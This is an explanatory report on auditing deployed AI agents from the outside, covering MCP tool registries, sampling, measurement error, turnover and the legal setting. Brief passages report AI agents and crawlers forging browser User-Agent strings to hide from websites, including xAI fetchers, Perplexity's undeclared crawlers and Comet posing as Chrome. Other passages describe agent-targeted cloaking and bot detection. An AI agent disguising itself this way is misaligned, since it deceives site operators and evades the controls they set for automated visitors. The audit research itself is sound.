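# Auditing deployed AI agents from the outside with web-measurement methods

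## What an outside audit measures and what it borrows from web measurement

An AI agent is a product in which a language model chooses and carries out steps, such as calling tools or operating a browser, to complete a task for its user. Agents on the market fill in forms, place orders and make bookings, which involves handling personal data and passing some of it to other organisations. The user mostly sees only the finished result. An outside audit tries to establish what the agent did to produce that result, without the cooperation of the agent's provider. The auditor is a researcher with no privileged access to the provider's systems, who can open an account, record a network connection or put up a website, but cannot read its logs.

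Researchers who audit an AI agent from the outside examine where the user's data goes, which outside organisations the agent calls during a task, and whether it follows the rules that its provider has published or that websites have set for automated visitors. They take most of their methods from web measurement, in which researchers send automated browsers to large numbers of websites and record what the sites do, often to count the companies that track visitors.

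### One request and the parties to it

Suppose a user asks a browser agent, an agent that operates a web browser, to "book me a table for two near my office on Friday". *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight such agents, uses a very similar request, for sushi, to show that a short prompt can involve visiting sites the user never named, accessing the user's location and calendar, and changing a record on another company's server. Software describes the current page to the model, the model returns an action such as a click or text for a form, and the software carries it out. This loop repeats until the task ends.

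The request first goes from the user's device to the agent's provider, which adds standing instructions and earlier conversation and sends everything to a language model, sometimes supplied by another company. To check the calendar, the agent may call a tool server, a program that offers functions to agents, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. According to the MCP documentation, a tool server can be a process on the user's own machine or a remote service. The agent may also load a skill, a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, for doing a kind of task. A skill for restaurant bookings might name the reservation service to try first. Finally, the agent opens a restaurant's website and enters the user's name and phone number.

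Each request to that website carries a User-Agent string, which identifies the client but which any client can forge. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) asked several AI search services about web pages the researchers ran and logged the requests that arrived. OpenAI's and Anthropic's page-fetching programs identified themselves, while xAI's sent the strings of ordinary browsers.

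| Party | What it receives in the booking | When an outsider can record it |
|---|---|---|
| User's device | The request and the answer, plus the web pages if the browser runs there | In most cases, since the auditor plays the user |
| Agent provider | The request, earlier chats, data from connected accounts, results from tools | Traffic between device and provider only; nothing inside the provider's servers |
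| Model supplier, if a separate company | The text that the provider assembles for the model | If the agent software runs on the auditor's machine |
| Tool server | Details of the call, such as date, place and party size | If the auditor runs the tool server or the software that calls it |
| Restaurant's website | Page requests, network address, User-Agent string, name and phone number | If the auditor runs the site, or the browser runs on the auditor's device |
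| Third parties on that website | Often the page address and an identifier, sometimes more | If the browser runs on the auditor's device |

The traffic an auditor can record therefore depends on where the browser runs. When Ukani and colleagues ran their tests, ChatGPT Agent and Google's Project Mariner used browsers in the cloud, Perplexity's Comet ran on the user's computer, and Browser Use offered both. With a cloud browser, a recorder on the auditor's device captures the exchange with the provider but not the visit to the restaurant's site.

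According to the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a tool server should receive only the context it needs, and the full conversation should stay with the host, the application that runs the agent. An application can break this principle by putting too much into a call. An auditor who operates a tool server can check for this, because the server's log records everything in the call.

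A third party is an organisation that receives data and is neither the user nor the service the user chose to deal with. An analytics company with a script on the restaurant's page is a clear case. A reservation service that the agent picked unprompted and a separate model supplier are less obvious cases, but both are third parties unless the user chose them. Measurement studies usually identify third parties more crudely, by domain name. *SoK* (Rieder, Raschke and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for detecting trackers, explains that the legal entity behind a web server is often not public, so researchers compare domains and accept that two domains may have one owner.

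The choice affects the count. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots in Chrome, recorded the traffic on their own device, and found that 17 of the 20 shared information with at least one third party. They excluded domains that belonged to the chatbot's owner, so Google Analytics on Google's Gemini did not count. One of the 17, Genspark, sent the whole prompt to Google in the address of an embedded map. A search for restaurants near an office could cause the same kind of data flow (one kind of data passing from one party to another).

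Figures like this are lower bounds. On ChatGPT, Jazlan and colleagues saw requests to the site's own domain that included fields related to the analytics tools Datadog and Statsig. A recorder on the device can show that such data reached the provider, but not whether the provider's servers then forwarded it to anyone.

For some of the rules in the third question, outside evidence will never be enough. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an auditor would need for a defensible verdict on compliance: a usable record of the action and its context, the chain of responsibility from user through agent, skill and tool to the final service, and protection of the record against tampering. If the record lacks a field that a rule depends on, the verdict is "undecidable", a separate result from compliance or violation. A provider's promise to delete chats after thirty days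 is undecidable from outside because deletion leaves no trace on any link in the table. A promise to respect robots.txt, the file that lists what automated visitors may read on a site, is much easier to check because the site's own log shows whether a visitor requested the file and which pages it then fetched.

### What developers disclose

Reading what developers publish takes less work than auditing their agents from the outside, but much of the safety information is missing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 fields of information on each of 30 prominent agents, drawn from documentation, websites, papers and correspondence with the companies. Of the 240 fields on safety (eight per agent), 135 (56%) had no public information. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23.

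The gaps extend to how agents behave on the web, which is closer to what an outside audit measures. For 16 agents, the researchers found no clear statement on robots.txt, CAPTCHAs, or how the agent accesses websites. Only seven had stable, published User-Agent strings and IP address ranges that sites could use to verify them. The index is current to 31 December 2025, so individual entries will have aged.

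Whether a field is empty or full does not show how well an agent behaves. Staufer and colleagues ran no behavioural tests, and they marked "none found" separately from a confirmed "none". They cite Perplexity, which publishes User-Agent strings for the bots it sends to websites. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, reported that Perplexity also used undeclared crawlers with generic browser signatures.

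Better disclosure would not fully close the gap, because control of an agent is often split. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, a product businesses use to build their own agents. HubSpot cannot foresee every setting in which a customer will use an agent, and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model. Neither could fully document what the finished agent does, even if it wanted to, so someone has to observe the agent in use.

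### The web census of 2016

Web researchers faced a similar problem with trackers, which visitors cannot see and sites seldom describe in full. *Online Tracking* (Englehardt and Narayanan, 2016) addressed it by measuring trackers on one million websites.

They began with a sampling frame, the list from which a study draws its subjects. Theirs was the million most popular sites according to Alexa, a company that ranked sites by visits from users of its browser toolbar. Their open-source tool, OpenWPM, drove copies of Firefox to each homepage and waited until the page had loaded or 90 seconds had passed. They used a full browser because a stripped-down one misses some content. In a comparison on 100 sites, the stripped-down browser loaded about 30% fewer HTML files, largely because many sites did not serve it advertisements. They acknowledged that some sites might still respond differently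 to a full browser in an Amazon data centre than to a person at home.

OpenWPM recorded each visit in three places. A proxy on the network connection captured requests and responses, a browser extension logged what the page's scripts did, and a monitor tracked changes to cookies on disk. The crawl of one million sites ran 20 browsers in parallel on one rented machine. It took 14 days and produced over 90 million requests, and 917,261 of the sites responded.

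Englehardt and Narayanan then classified a third party as a tracker on a given page if either of two public blocklists, EasyList and EasyPrivacy, would have blocked the request. Such lists miss many trackers, especially new ones, so the count is too low. Treating every third party as a tracker would make it too high.

The last step was a division:

prevalence = sites on which the practice appeared ÷ sites that loaded

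Of the 917,261 sites that loaded, 14,371 (1.6%) used canvas fingerprinting, a way of recognising a device by small differences in how it draws an image. Dividing by the full million sites would have given 1.4%, because it would have counted every site that failed to load as free of the practice.

The census found more than 81,000 third parties present on at least two sites, but only 123 of them appeared on more than 1% of sites. A study of a few dozen sites could not have shown this distribution. It matters in practice because pressure on a few companies can change what most people encounter. Englehardt and Narayanan saw signs of this in their data, where the most prominent trackers had largely stopped using canvas fingerprinting after a 2014 study of it drew public criticism.

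### What changes when the subject is an agent

Part of the web-measurement method applies to agent audits almost unchanged. *Ads for Agents* (2026) reports a census of public MCP servers in which the researchers' client identified itself, performed the protocol's opening handshake and requested each server's lists of tools, prompts and resources. An MCP server responds to these requests much as a website serves its homepage.

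An agent does nothing until someone gives it a task, so the unit of measurement is one run of one task on one agent. Testing 30 agents on 10 tasks, with 5 runs of each, takes 1,500 sessions. Any finding also holds only for the tasks tried. The web census had a mild form of this problem. When Englehardt and Narayanan visited four inner pages as well as the homepage on the top 10,000 sites, the average number of third parties per site rose from 22 to 34. Agents' behaviour can vary far more, since a request for a table and a request for a tax form may share no tools or websites.

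Agents also vary between runs of the same task, so not seeing a behavior in one session is weak evidence that it never happens. In a similar study of AI services, Chen, Canini and colleagues tested most conditions in at least three independent runs. When the agent works on its provider's servers, an outside auditor cannot install the kind of network proxy that OpenWPM used.

There is also no complete public list of agents. Staufer and colleagues started from 95 candidates and kept 30, while one directory they consulted has more than 600 entries. Tool servers and skills have their own registries.

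The last difference is that an agent is itself an automated visitor to other people's websites, many of which try to spot such visitors. Recognising them is called bot detection, whether or not the site then blocks them. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) sorts the signals into four classes: the declared User-Agent string and accompanying headers, the network address, technical traits of the connection and browser, and behaviour over time. To learn whether such traits tell agents apart, *FP-Agent* (2026) sent seven browsing agents to a honey site, a website that an auditor builds to record what visiting agents do.

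A site that recognises an agent may refuse it or may cloak, which means showing visitors different content at the same address depending on who they appear to be. Cloaking aimed at agents is harder to notice than the older kind aimed at search engines, because a person who clicked on a search result saw the real page and could compare, while an agent's user sees only the answer. This makes it harder for an auditor to identify the cause of an agent's behaviour. If the agent books a worse restaurant, the reason may be the agent itself or what the better restaurant's site showed it.

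An agent's traffic is a poor proxy for a person's. In *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), agent-driven crawls recorded more third-party tracking than ordinary automated crawls and found more of the trackers that human participants had encountered. However, they also recorded activity absent from the human visits.

### Kinds of error

Any audit will miscount some cases. Recall is the share of real cases that a measurement finds, and precision is the share of reported cases that are real. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the measurement wrongly reports. People often confuse it with the share of reports that are wrong, but the two can differ widely.

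Chen, Chen and Karray planted differences between what a test site served to agents and what it served to browsers. Their method found 97% of these differences and kept false alarms below 1%. The table applies a recall of 97% and a false-alarm rate of exactly 1% to two imaginary surveys of 10,000 sites.

| | 1,000 sites cloak | 100 sites cloak |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases found | 970 | 97 |
| Real cases missed | 30 | 3 |
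| Harmless sites wrongly reported | 90 | 99 |
| Total reported | 1,060 | 196 |
| Precision | 91.5% | 49.5% |

With the same instrument, the share of reported cases that are real falls from nine in ten when the practice is common to about half when it is rare. In the second survey, an auditor using the raw count would also estimate prevalence at nearly 2%, twice the true figure. An auditor looking for rare misconduct needs either a much lower false-alarm rate or a second check on every reported case.

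Precision is easier to measure than recall because an auditor can check the reports by hand. Englehardt and Narayanan did this for canvas fingerprinting and found 4 mistakes among 3,493 scripts, a precision of 99.9%. Their check did not cover scripts that their criteria had missed. To estimate recall, an auditor needs cases with known answers, and usually plants them. For agents, the planted case can be a canary value, a unique piece of made-up data such as a phone number that exists nowhere else. The auditor can then trace where the data went by seeing where the value later appears.

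Even with perfect detection, an audit can suffer from sampling bias, where the agents in the sample differ systematically from the agents the auditor wants to draw conclusions about. The AI Agent Index included a product only if it attracted substantial public interest, came from a company worth at least a billion dollars, or came from a developer already prominent in AI safety commitments and similar schemes. It excluded agents built for a single field, such as legal analysis. Its finding that 56% of safety fields had no public information therefore applies to large, general-purpose products, and a small company's booking agent could be better or worse.

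## Listing the agents and tools, drawing a sample and following it over time

There is no complete public list of agents. But anyone can download the registries of tool servers and skills, and researchers have counted their contents repeatedly since 2025. Most evidence on sampling in this field therefore concerns tools, although sampling agents raises the same problems.

### What counts as one

A tool server can appear in a registry as a name, as several versions under that name, and as one or more endpoints, the network addresses where it answers. Its publisher may also list dozens of similar servers. The auditor has to choose which of these to count, because every percentage depends on that choice. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected the whole official MCP registry in August 2026 and counted 21,643 servers but 72,606 version records. Bharti (2026), in *Registry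 Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, counted 11,900 publishers behind about 19,000 server names in the same registry.

Suppose one publisher lists 50 near-identical servers that all send data to an analytics company, and 50 other publishers each list one server that sends none. Half of the servers send data to the company, but only one of the 51 publishers runs servers that do. Someone choosing a server from the list would care more about the share of servers, while a regulator deciding how many companies to contact would care more about the share of publishers.

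Auditors usually count skills by their content. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) computed a hash, or short fingerprint, of each skill's files and counted skills with the same hash once. Changing one word changes the hash, so an edited copy counts as a new skill. For hosted agents, the only stable unit is the product name. The provider can replace the model behind that name at any time, so the auditor should record the date of each run and any version the product displays.

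### What each list leaves out

| Sampling frame | What it lists | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Official MCP registry | Servers that their publishers registered | Unregistered servers, and the tools each server offers |
| Third-party directories | Servers from submissions, code repositories and other directories | Servers nobody submitted or found, and often those without public code |
| Skill marketplaces | Skills that the marketplace hosts or links to | Skills that people share only through code repositories or privately |
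| Browser extension stores | Agents that run as extensions | Agents with their own browser or a browser in the cloud |
| Internet scans | Servers that answer on public addresses | Servers on users' own machines, and many that require a login |

All five public lists omit private and company-internal agents. A company can build an agent and connect it to internal tool servers without listing any of them. Findings from public lists do not extend to these agents, which may handle payroll or customer records. An outsider could study them only with the company's help.

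The official registry is the easiest frame to define because its interface lets anyone page through every entry, but a crawler can still stop too early. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) reported that the registry contained 29 remote endpoints in total. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) counted 7,057 servers that were available only remotely in mid-July 2026. When Kraishan harvested the registry, each page held 100 records and about 36% of all records declared a remote endpoint, so 29 is close to what a single page would yield. Stopping after one page would explain the gap, though nothing confirms this. To guard against this mistake, Afsar's harvester records the number of pages and whether the sweep finished.

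Third-party directories are larger, but researchers tend to choose the ones that are easy to crawl. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) started from a list of 27 registries and kept five that were large, displayed all their servers and accepted public submissions. They then added npm, the main repository for JavaScript packages, and collected 67,057 servers in total. Their criteria suit a study of open marketplaces but exclude any catalogue whose operator decides what goes in.

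Internet scans can find servers that nobody registered. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took candidates from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for Internet-connected machines, and confirmed each with the protocol's opening handshake. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) combined eleven sources, including scan databases, package registries and public logs of website certificates. The last of four runs in July 2026 began with 4,110 candidate addresses and confirmed 296 servers. The four runs together confirmed 640. Two months earlier, Censys, a company that scans the Internet, had estimated that there were more than 21,000.

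Scanners can also miss endpoints when the protocol changes. A revision of MCP on 28 July 2026 removed the opening handshake. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 endpoints in October with both the old handshake request and its replacement. Of the 626 that revealed which protocol they used, 29 answered only the new request. A scanner that used only the handshake would have missed those 29.

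### What the censuses counted

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, crawled six directories in the summer of 2025. They found 16,950 distinct servers and discarded 8,890 of them (52.4%) as low-value or abandoned. The remaining 8,060 servers and 341 client programs made up 8,401 valid projects. Their rules excluded placeholders, unmodified templates, unmodified copies and projects that had not changed in the past year. In a manual check of 500 entries, the filter was 93.5% accurate.

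The rule about age is questionable for an audit of behaviour, because a small server that works may need no updates and people can go on using it for years. Guo and colleagues also report that 21.9% of the servers they kept had been inactive for over a year, so they cannot have applied the rule to every entry. An auditor who wants to know what users encounter would do better to keep old projects and record their age.

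For *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) collected 414,733 listings from 17 marketplaces. Of these, 368,754 led to a usable code repository. After merging listings with the same repository, they had 124,267 projects, about one for every three usable listings. One Chinese directory, mcpmarket.cn, had 134,905 usable listings, more than the number of distinct projects in all 17 marketplaces, so it almost certainly lists many repositories more than once.

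The requirement for public source code excludes closed-source servers. This may be why only 2,906 of the 10,338 listings on Smithery, a marketplace that also hosts servers, passed the checks. Merging by repository also counts several servers as one when a developer keeps them in the same repository.

The three totals of 8,401, 21,643 and 124,267 therefore cannot be used to measure growth, because they come from different lists and the researchers applied different rules about what to keep. Measuring growth requires counting the same list by the same rule each time. Afsar did this with the official registry and found 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August.

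Overlap between marketplaces is harder to measure than their size. Guo and colleagues put the share of projects that appear in more than one market at 41.9% in one passage and 32.3% in another. Both figures are too low for their own market totals, which add up to 19,346 valid servers across six markets, or 2.4 listings for each of the 8,060 distinct servers. Many listings have a missing or incorrect repository link, so Guo and colleagues also compared descriptions, authors and licences. The result depends on how similar two entries must be to count as one.

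### Entries that fail to download or run

Holzbauer and colleagues collected skills from three marketplaces and from GitHub, the code-hosting site where most skills are stored. After removing duplicates, they had 238,180 skills.

| Source | Skills listed | Skills retrieved | Skills added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 16,755 | 16,755 | 16,755 |
| SkillsDirectory | 32,896 | 17,611 | 17,611 |
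| Skills.sh | 79,735 | 125,928 | 112,231 |
| GitHub | 142,824 | 136,095 | 91,583 |

ClawHub stores the skills itself, and the researchers lost none of those they had indexed there. SkillsDirectory and Skills.sh link to repositories elsewhere, and 21,800 skills in marketplace indexes were no longer in the repositories. The researchers could retrieve only 55,366 of the skills listed on Skills.sh directly, but their total for that marketplace is higher than the number listed because they also extracted unlisted skills from the same repositories. They missed a further 13,304 skills on SkillsDirectory because their crawler skipped one large subdirectory.

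An auditor who does not separate these causes may mistake a software fault for a feature of the marketplace. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to download 5,128 entries from ClawHub and obtained 1,520, or 30%. They logged 286 of the failures and could retrieve 269 of those when they tried again. One cause was a rule for separating the author's name from the skill's name, which failed when the author's name contained a hyphen. The other 3,322 failures have no logged explanation. Their crawler also seems to have reached only part of the marketplace, since Holzbauer and colleagues indexed three times as many ClawHub skills in roughly the same period.

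An auditor can calculate how far missing entries could shift a result. Suppose 152 of the 1,520 retrieved skills (10%) send data to a third party. The true share is 3% if none of the 3,608 missing skills do, and 73% if all of them do. It is probably close to 10% if the retrieval failures were unrelated to what the skills do, but the auditor has to show that they were, for example by retrying a random sample of the failures by hand and testing any skills retrieved.

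Registry entries that download may still not run. Afsar randomly sampled 400 of the 7,258 servers in the official registry that developers had published on npm to run locally, and tried each one once, without repairs or login details. Only 195 (48.8%) completed the handshake. Another 53 needed credentials, 150 failed to start or respond properly, and two packages were unavailable. Because Afsar didn't retry any servers, 48.8% is a lower bound on the share that could run.

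Most studies do not report such a figure because their samples contain only servers that work. Afsar ran the same test on a hand-picked list of 24 well-known servers, and 16 (66.7%) started. With so few servers, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 82%, so chance could account for the difference. A higher rate on a hand-picked list is still plausible, because people who compile such lists tend to leave out servers they cannot get working.

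At Afsar's rate, an auditor who needs 200 working servers should draw about 410. The auditor can also replace each failure with the next server on the list until 200 work, but the findings then apply only to servers that run, and the auditor should publish the number of failures. Local packages are also a shrinking share of the registry. The kind that Afsar tested fell from 35.1% to 30.7% in 39 days as the number of remote servers grew faster.

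### Estimating how many servers no list contains

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked animals in a second catch. The same method, capture-recapture, works with two lists of servers:

estimated total = (entries on list A × entries on list B) ÷ entries on both lists

Suppose list A has 6,000 servers, list B has 5,000, and they share 2,000. List A then contains 40% of the servers on list B. If list B is a fair sample of all servers, list A should contain 40% of those too, which makes the total 6,000 ÷ 0.4 = 15,000. The two lists together contain 9,000 different servers, so about 6,000 are on neither.

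The calculation assumes that a server on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Directories that copy each other break this assumption. Suppose the true total is 15,000 and the operator of list B found 3,500 servers independently, 1,400 of which are also on list A. The operator then copied another 1,500 from list A. List B still has 5,000 entries, but 2,900 of them are now on both lists, and the estimate falls to about 10,300. If the operator had copied all 5,000 entries from list A, the estimate would be 6,000, which is 9,000 too low.

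Popularity causes the same bias without any copying, because a well-known server tends to appear on every list. Other problems raise the estimate. If the auditor fails to recognise 200 of the 2,000 shared entries because their names differ, the estimate rises from 15,000 to about 16,700. Lists with different specialities, such as local packages and remote endpoints, also share few entries, which makes the estimate too high.

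Padilla's third and fourth scans, run three days apart, confirmed 464 and 296 servers, with 271 in both. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of about 507, fewer than the 640 servers confirmed over all four scans. Both scans used the same eleven sources, so a server missed by one was likely to be missed by the other. Two lists from unrelated methods, such as a registry and an Internet scan, would give a better estimate. Where copying between lists is likely, the auditor should present the result as a minimum. An estimate from two public lists also leaves out company-internal servers, which have no chance of appearing on either.

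### Sampling by listing or by use

A random draw from a registry gives a server with no users the same chance as one with millions. This is the right way to find out what is on offer, but it poorly represents what people use. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 tools from 19,388 MCP servers and compared their numbers with download counts. Tools for software work made up 67% of tools and 90% of downloads. Tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, made up 36% of tools and 65% of downloads. Servers from established companies provided 5% of the tools but accounted for 45 million of the 78 million downloads.

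Suppose 10 servers out of 1,000 account for 60% of use, and the other 990 share the rest equally. None of the 10 popular servers sends data to an analytics company, but a fifth of the others do. The practice then affects 19.8% of servers and 8% of use. If only the 10 popular servers sent data, the figures would be 1% and 60%.

Web researchers face the same choice and usually sample sites by how much people use them. The 2016 web census relied on Alexa's ranking, which ended in 2022. Two common replacements are Tranco and the Chrome User Experience Report (CrUX), neither of which covers agents or tools. Tranco combines several rankings over a month to reduce daily swings and manipulation, while CrUX groups sites by their popularity among Chrome users.

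Download counts are the nearest substitute, but Stein could match them to only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. They also measure installations rather than calls to the tool. A developer who sets up a coding agent on a new virtual machine every day adds to the count each time, but using a connector built into a chatbot doesn't add to it at all. On Smithery, which counts uses directly and includes remote servers, software tools made up 80% of use, compared with 90% of downloads. This suggests that download counts overrepresent developers.

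An auditor can cover both questions by dividing the list into popularity bands, drawing at random from each, and then weighting the bands by their number of servers or by their use. The bands have to cover the whole list. Sohail took 50 servers from each of three parts of Smithery's ranking: the top 50, ranks 201 to 250 and ranks 1,001 to 1,050. This ensures variety, but servers outside those ranges, such as those ranked 51 to 200, had no chance of selection, and weighting cannot correct for that.

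### Servers that share a publisher

Servers from the same publisher often share code and hosting, so testing a second one adds less information than testing another publisher's server. The 1,000 endpoints that Wang, Zhu and colleagues drew at random from the official registry belonged to only 685 domains. When they tested the endpoints again in November 2026, they could identify which protocol 549 of them used, and 72.9% of those supported only the old protocol.

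If the 549 endpoints were independent, the 95% interval would run from 69.0% to 76.4%. The researchers also calculated it by resampling whole domains, which keeps related endpoints together, and got 59.2% to 82.4%, an interval about three times as wide. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 549 endpoints gave the same precision as about 56 independent ones.

That may be too pessimistic, since one "domain" was a hosting platform with 110 entries that may belong to unrelated developers. Grouping by publisher name has the opposite weakness, because one company can publish under several names. An auditor can report both groupings, or limit the problem by drawing publishers first and testing no more than a few servers from each. Without weighting, a sample drawn this way estimates what a typical publisher does, and large publishers count for less than their share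 of the list.

### How entries change

A sample also goes out of date, because a server can change while its name stays the same. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one. Of these, 51.1% had at some point changed the description, packages or endpoints they advertised, and 40.6% had made at least one change that Kraishan calls silent, meaning that the description or destination changed but the identifiers did not. In 370 cases (4.2%), the endpoint had moved to a different host under the same registry identity. The protocol does not notify software already connected to such a server that its data now goes to a different host.

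Many of these changes are probably harmless. Correcting a spelling mistake in a description counts as a silent change, and Kraishan expects most of the moves to be routine migrations. The percentages also exclude servers with only one version, which could not show a change. Of all 21,643 servers, 21.0% had changed something and 1.7% had moved host. But the registry does not record what each server's tools do, so these figures miss changes that affect only the tools.

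Bharti followed the same registry for 89 days in 2026 using 120 saved copies. Three-quarters of the servers' entries never changed in that time. Within any 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way, and 3.3% had a change to the description.

On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. Compounding that rate over 30 days predicts that 35.8% of servers will have changed, three times the measured figure. The prediction is too high because compounding assumes that each change affects a new server, whereas 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes.

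Even with changes so concentrated, an auditor who rechecks mainly the servers that have changed before can miss most changed descriptions. In Bharti's test, rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes caught about 20% of the known servers whose description changed next. It caught only about 10% of all servers with a changed description, because roughly half of them had joined the registry after the ranking. New servers also change more often in their first weeks than later.

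Endpoints disappear faster than registry entries. In October, Wang, Zhu and colleagues identified the protocol of 626 endpoints. A month later, they could no longer do so for 86 of them (14%), mostly because the endpoints were unreachable. At least 46 of the 86 were on a single host with a connection fault. The registry still listed 78 of the 86 at the same address.

Padilla reported much faster turnover, with 41.6% of confirmed servers gone after three days. The two samples differ, and Padilla also counted every server missing from the next scan as gone. Some of those servers may have come back later. In Bharti's data, all but 133 of the 885 entries that vanished from the registry at some point were back by the end. An auditor should retry a missing server over several days before counting it as lost.

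When endpoints drop out of the count, the change can also look like a trend. The share of endpoints that supported only the old protocol fell from 79.7% in October to 72.9% in November, a drop of 6.8 points. Among the 540 endpoints that revealed their protocol in both months, the drop was 5.0 points, so about a quarter of the apparent change came from endpoints entering or leaving the count. Wang, Zhu and colleagues could separate the two effects because they tested the same 1,000 endpoints each time and kept the failures in their records.

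### When to repeat an audit and what to freeze

The right interval between measurements depends on how much of the result the auditor will allow to go out of date. If the limit is 5%, Bharti's rates suggest that descriptions will reach it after about 53 days. If a change to any part of the registry entry counts, 5% of entries will have changed within 13 days.

The list itself goes out of date even faster. The official registry grew from 24,135 servers when Afsar counted them on 22 August 2026 to 49,562 records when Wang, Zhu and colleagues downloaded it on 24 October. If the two counts are comparable, that is about 400 new entries a day. At that rate, a list made in late October would lack about 5% of the registry after a week and 20% after a month.

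| Task | Reason | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Download the list again | 5% of entries missing after a week | Weekly |
| Compare registry entries with saved copies | 5% changed within 13 days | Weekly, by script |
| Contact the endpoints in the sample | 14% stopped revealing their protocol within a month | Monthly, with retries |
| Repeat the behavioural tests | Rate of change unknown | Monthly, and soon after a recorded change |

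The last interval is a judgement, because neither Bharti nor Kraishan observed what the servers did. The interval also has to fit the auditor's budget. Bharti found that about 39 descriptions changed per day. Software can recheck that many texts in minutes, but testing 39 servers on 10 tasks with 5 runs each takes 1,950 sessions, so most auditors will have to test a sample.

A practical design is to follow one sample over time and add a proportional share of new servers each month. For example, 1,000 servers from a list of 49,562 is a 2% sample. If 12,100 servers join in the following month, drawing about 240 of them keeps the same proportion. The original 1,000 show how existing servers change, and the enlarged sample describes the current registry.

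The auditor should save the complete list on the day of the draw, since nobody can reconstruct it later from the live registry. Afsar published the random seed and a hash of the exact list, which lets others repeat the draw and check that they have the same starting point. For local packages, the auditor can keep the files and run the old version beside the new one. If only the new version sends data to a third party, the update is the likely cause. The auditor cannot do this with remote servers or hosted agents, so has to save what they return in each round, including the full list of tools and their descriptions.

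The measuring software should stay the same between rounds too. When a protocol revision forces a change, running the old and new software side by side for one round shows how much of any difference comes from the software. Even small differences between programs can produce false changes. Bharti at first found 781 screening results that no longer matched the current descriptions, but 34 of the mismatches arose only because one program removed blank spaces before computing the hash and the other did not. The registry's publication date does not show how old a server is, because it resets with every new version.

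The auditor needs a rule for servers that move. Three of the 86 endpoints that Wang, Zhu and colleagues lost had moved to new addresses, but the team kept contacting the October addresses and did not test the new ones. This approach shows what happens to users who never update their settings. To see what a new user would get, an auditor would instead look up each server by name and test its current address.

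## Permission, harm to third parties and disclosure

After drawing the sample, the auditor has to establish whether each planned run is lawful and whom it could harm. The agent's provider, the websites the agent visits and any tool servers it calls may each have their own terms, and permission from one does not cover the others.

### Terms of service

Terms of service often forbid practices that audits need, such as automated use and accounts in invented names. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use, for example, barred users from automatically extracting output and from bypassing rate limits. The most likely penalty for a breach is a suspended account, which can end a study before it is finished. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements through volunteers' browsers.

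A website can also sue for breach of contract. The data company hiQ Labs scraped public LinkedIn profiles, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that this was not unauthorised access under federal hacking law. But according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), the trial court found that hiQ's scraping and fake profiles had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. A researcher with a few test accounts does far less damage than a business built on scraped profiles, but could still breach the same kind of clause.

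### Computer-misuse law in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the access allowed. It carries criminal penalties, and victims can sue if they lose at least $5,000 within a year. Researchers long worried that breaking a website's terms could count as a crime under the Act.

The researchers in *Sandvig v. Barr* had a plan much like an agent audit. To test whether hiring websites discriminated, they wanted to create fictitious job seekers and employers, which the sites' terms forbade. In 2020, a federal district court in Washington, D.C. held that breaking such terms would not by itself violate the CFAA, and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution. Other courts do not have to follow that decision.

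A year later, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court narrowed the Act nationwide. A police officer had taken money to search a licence-plate database. The Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they are allowed to see. An auditor who opens an ordinary account and uses it normally is therefore fairly safe. But the Court left open, in a footnote, whether a contract can put an area off limits or only a technical barrier can.

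Under the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy, federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as work on security flaws, so a study of which advertisers receive a user's data may fall outside it. The policy also doesn't prevent private companies from suing.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon from the user's account. Search Engine Journal reports that Amazon demanded in October 2025 that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Chrome and identify its agents. Perplexity replied that Comet acts for users who have granted it access to their accounts. Amazon sued in November under the CFAA and a similar California law.

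In March 2026, a district judge barred Perplexity's Comet from Amazon, finding that it probably entered accounts with "the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (MediaPost, *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*). The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect and vacated it on 4 August. On 10 September it refused another request from Amazon to keep Comet out (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case is back in the district court, and no court has finally decided Amazon's claims.

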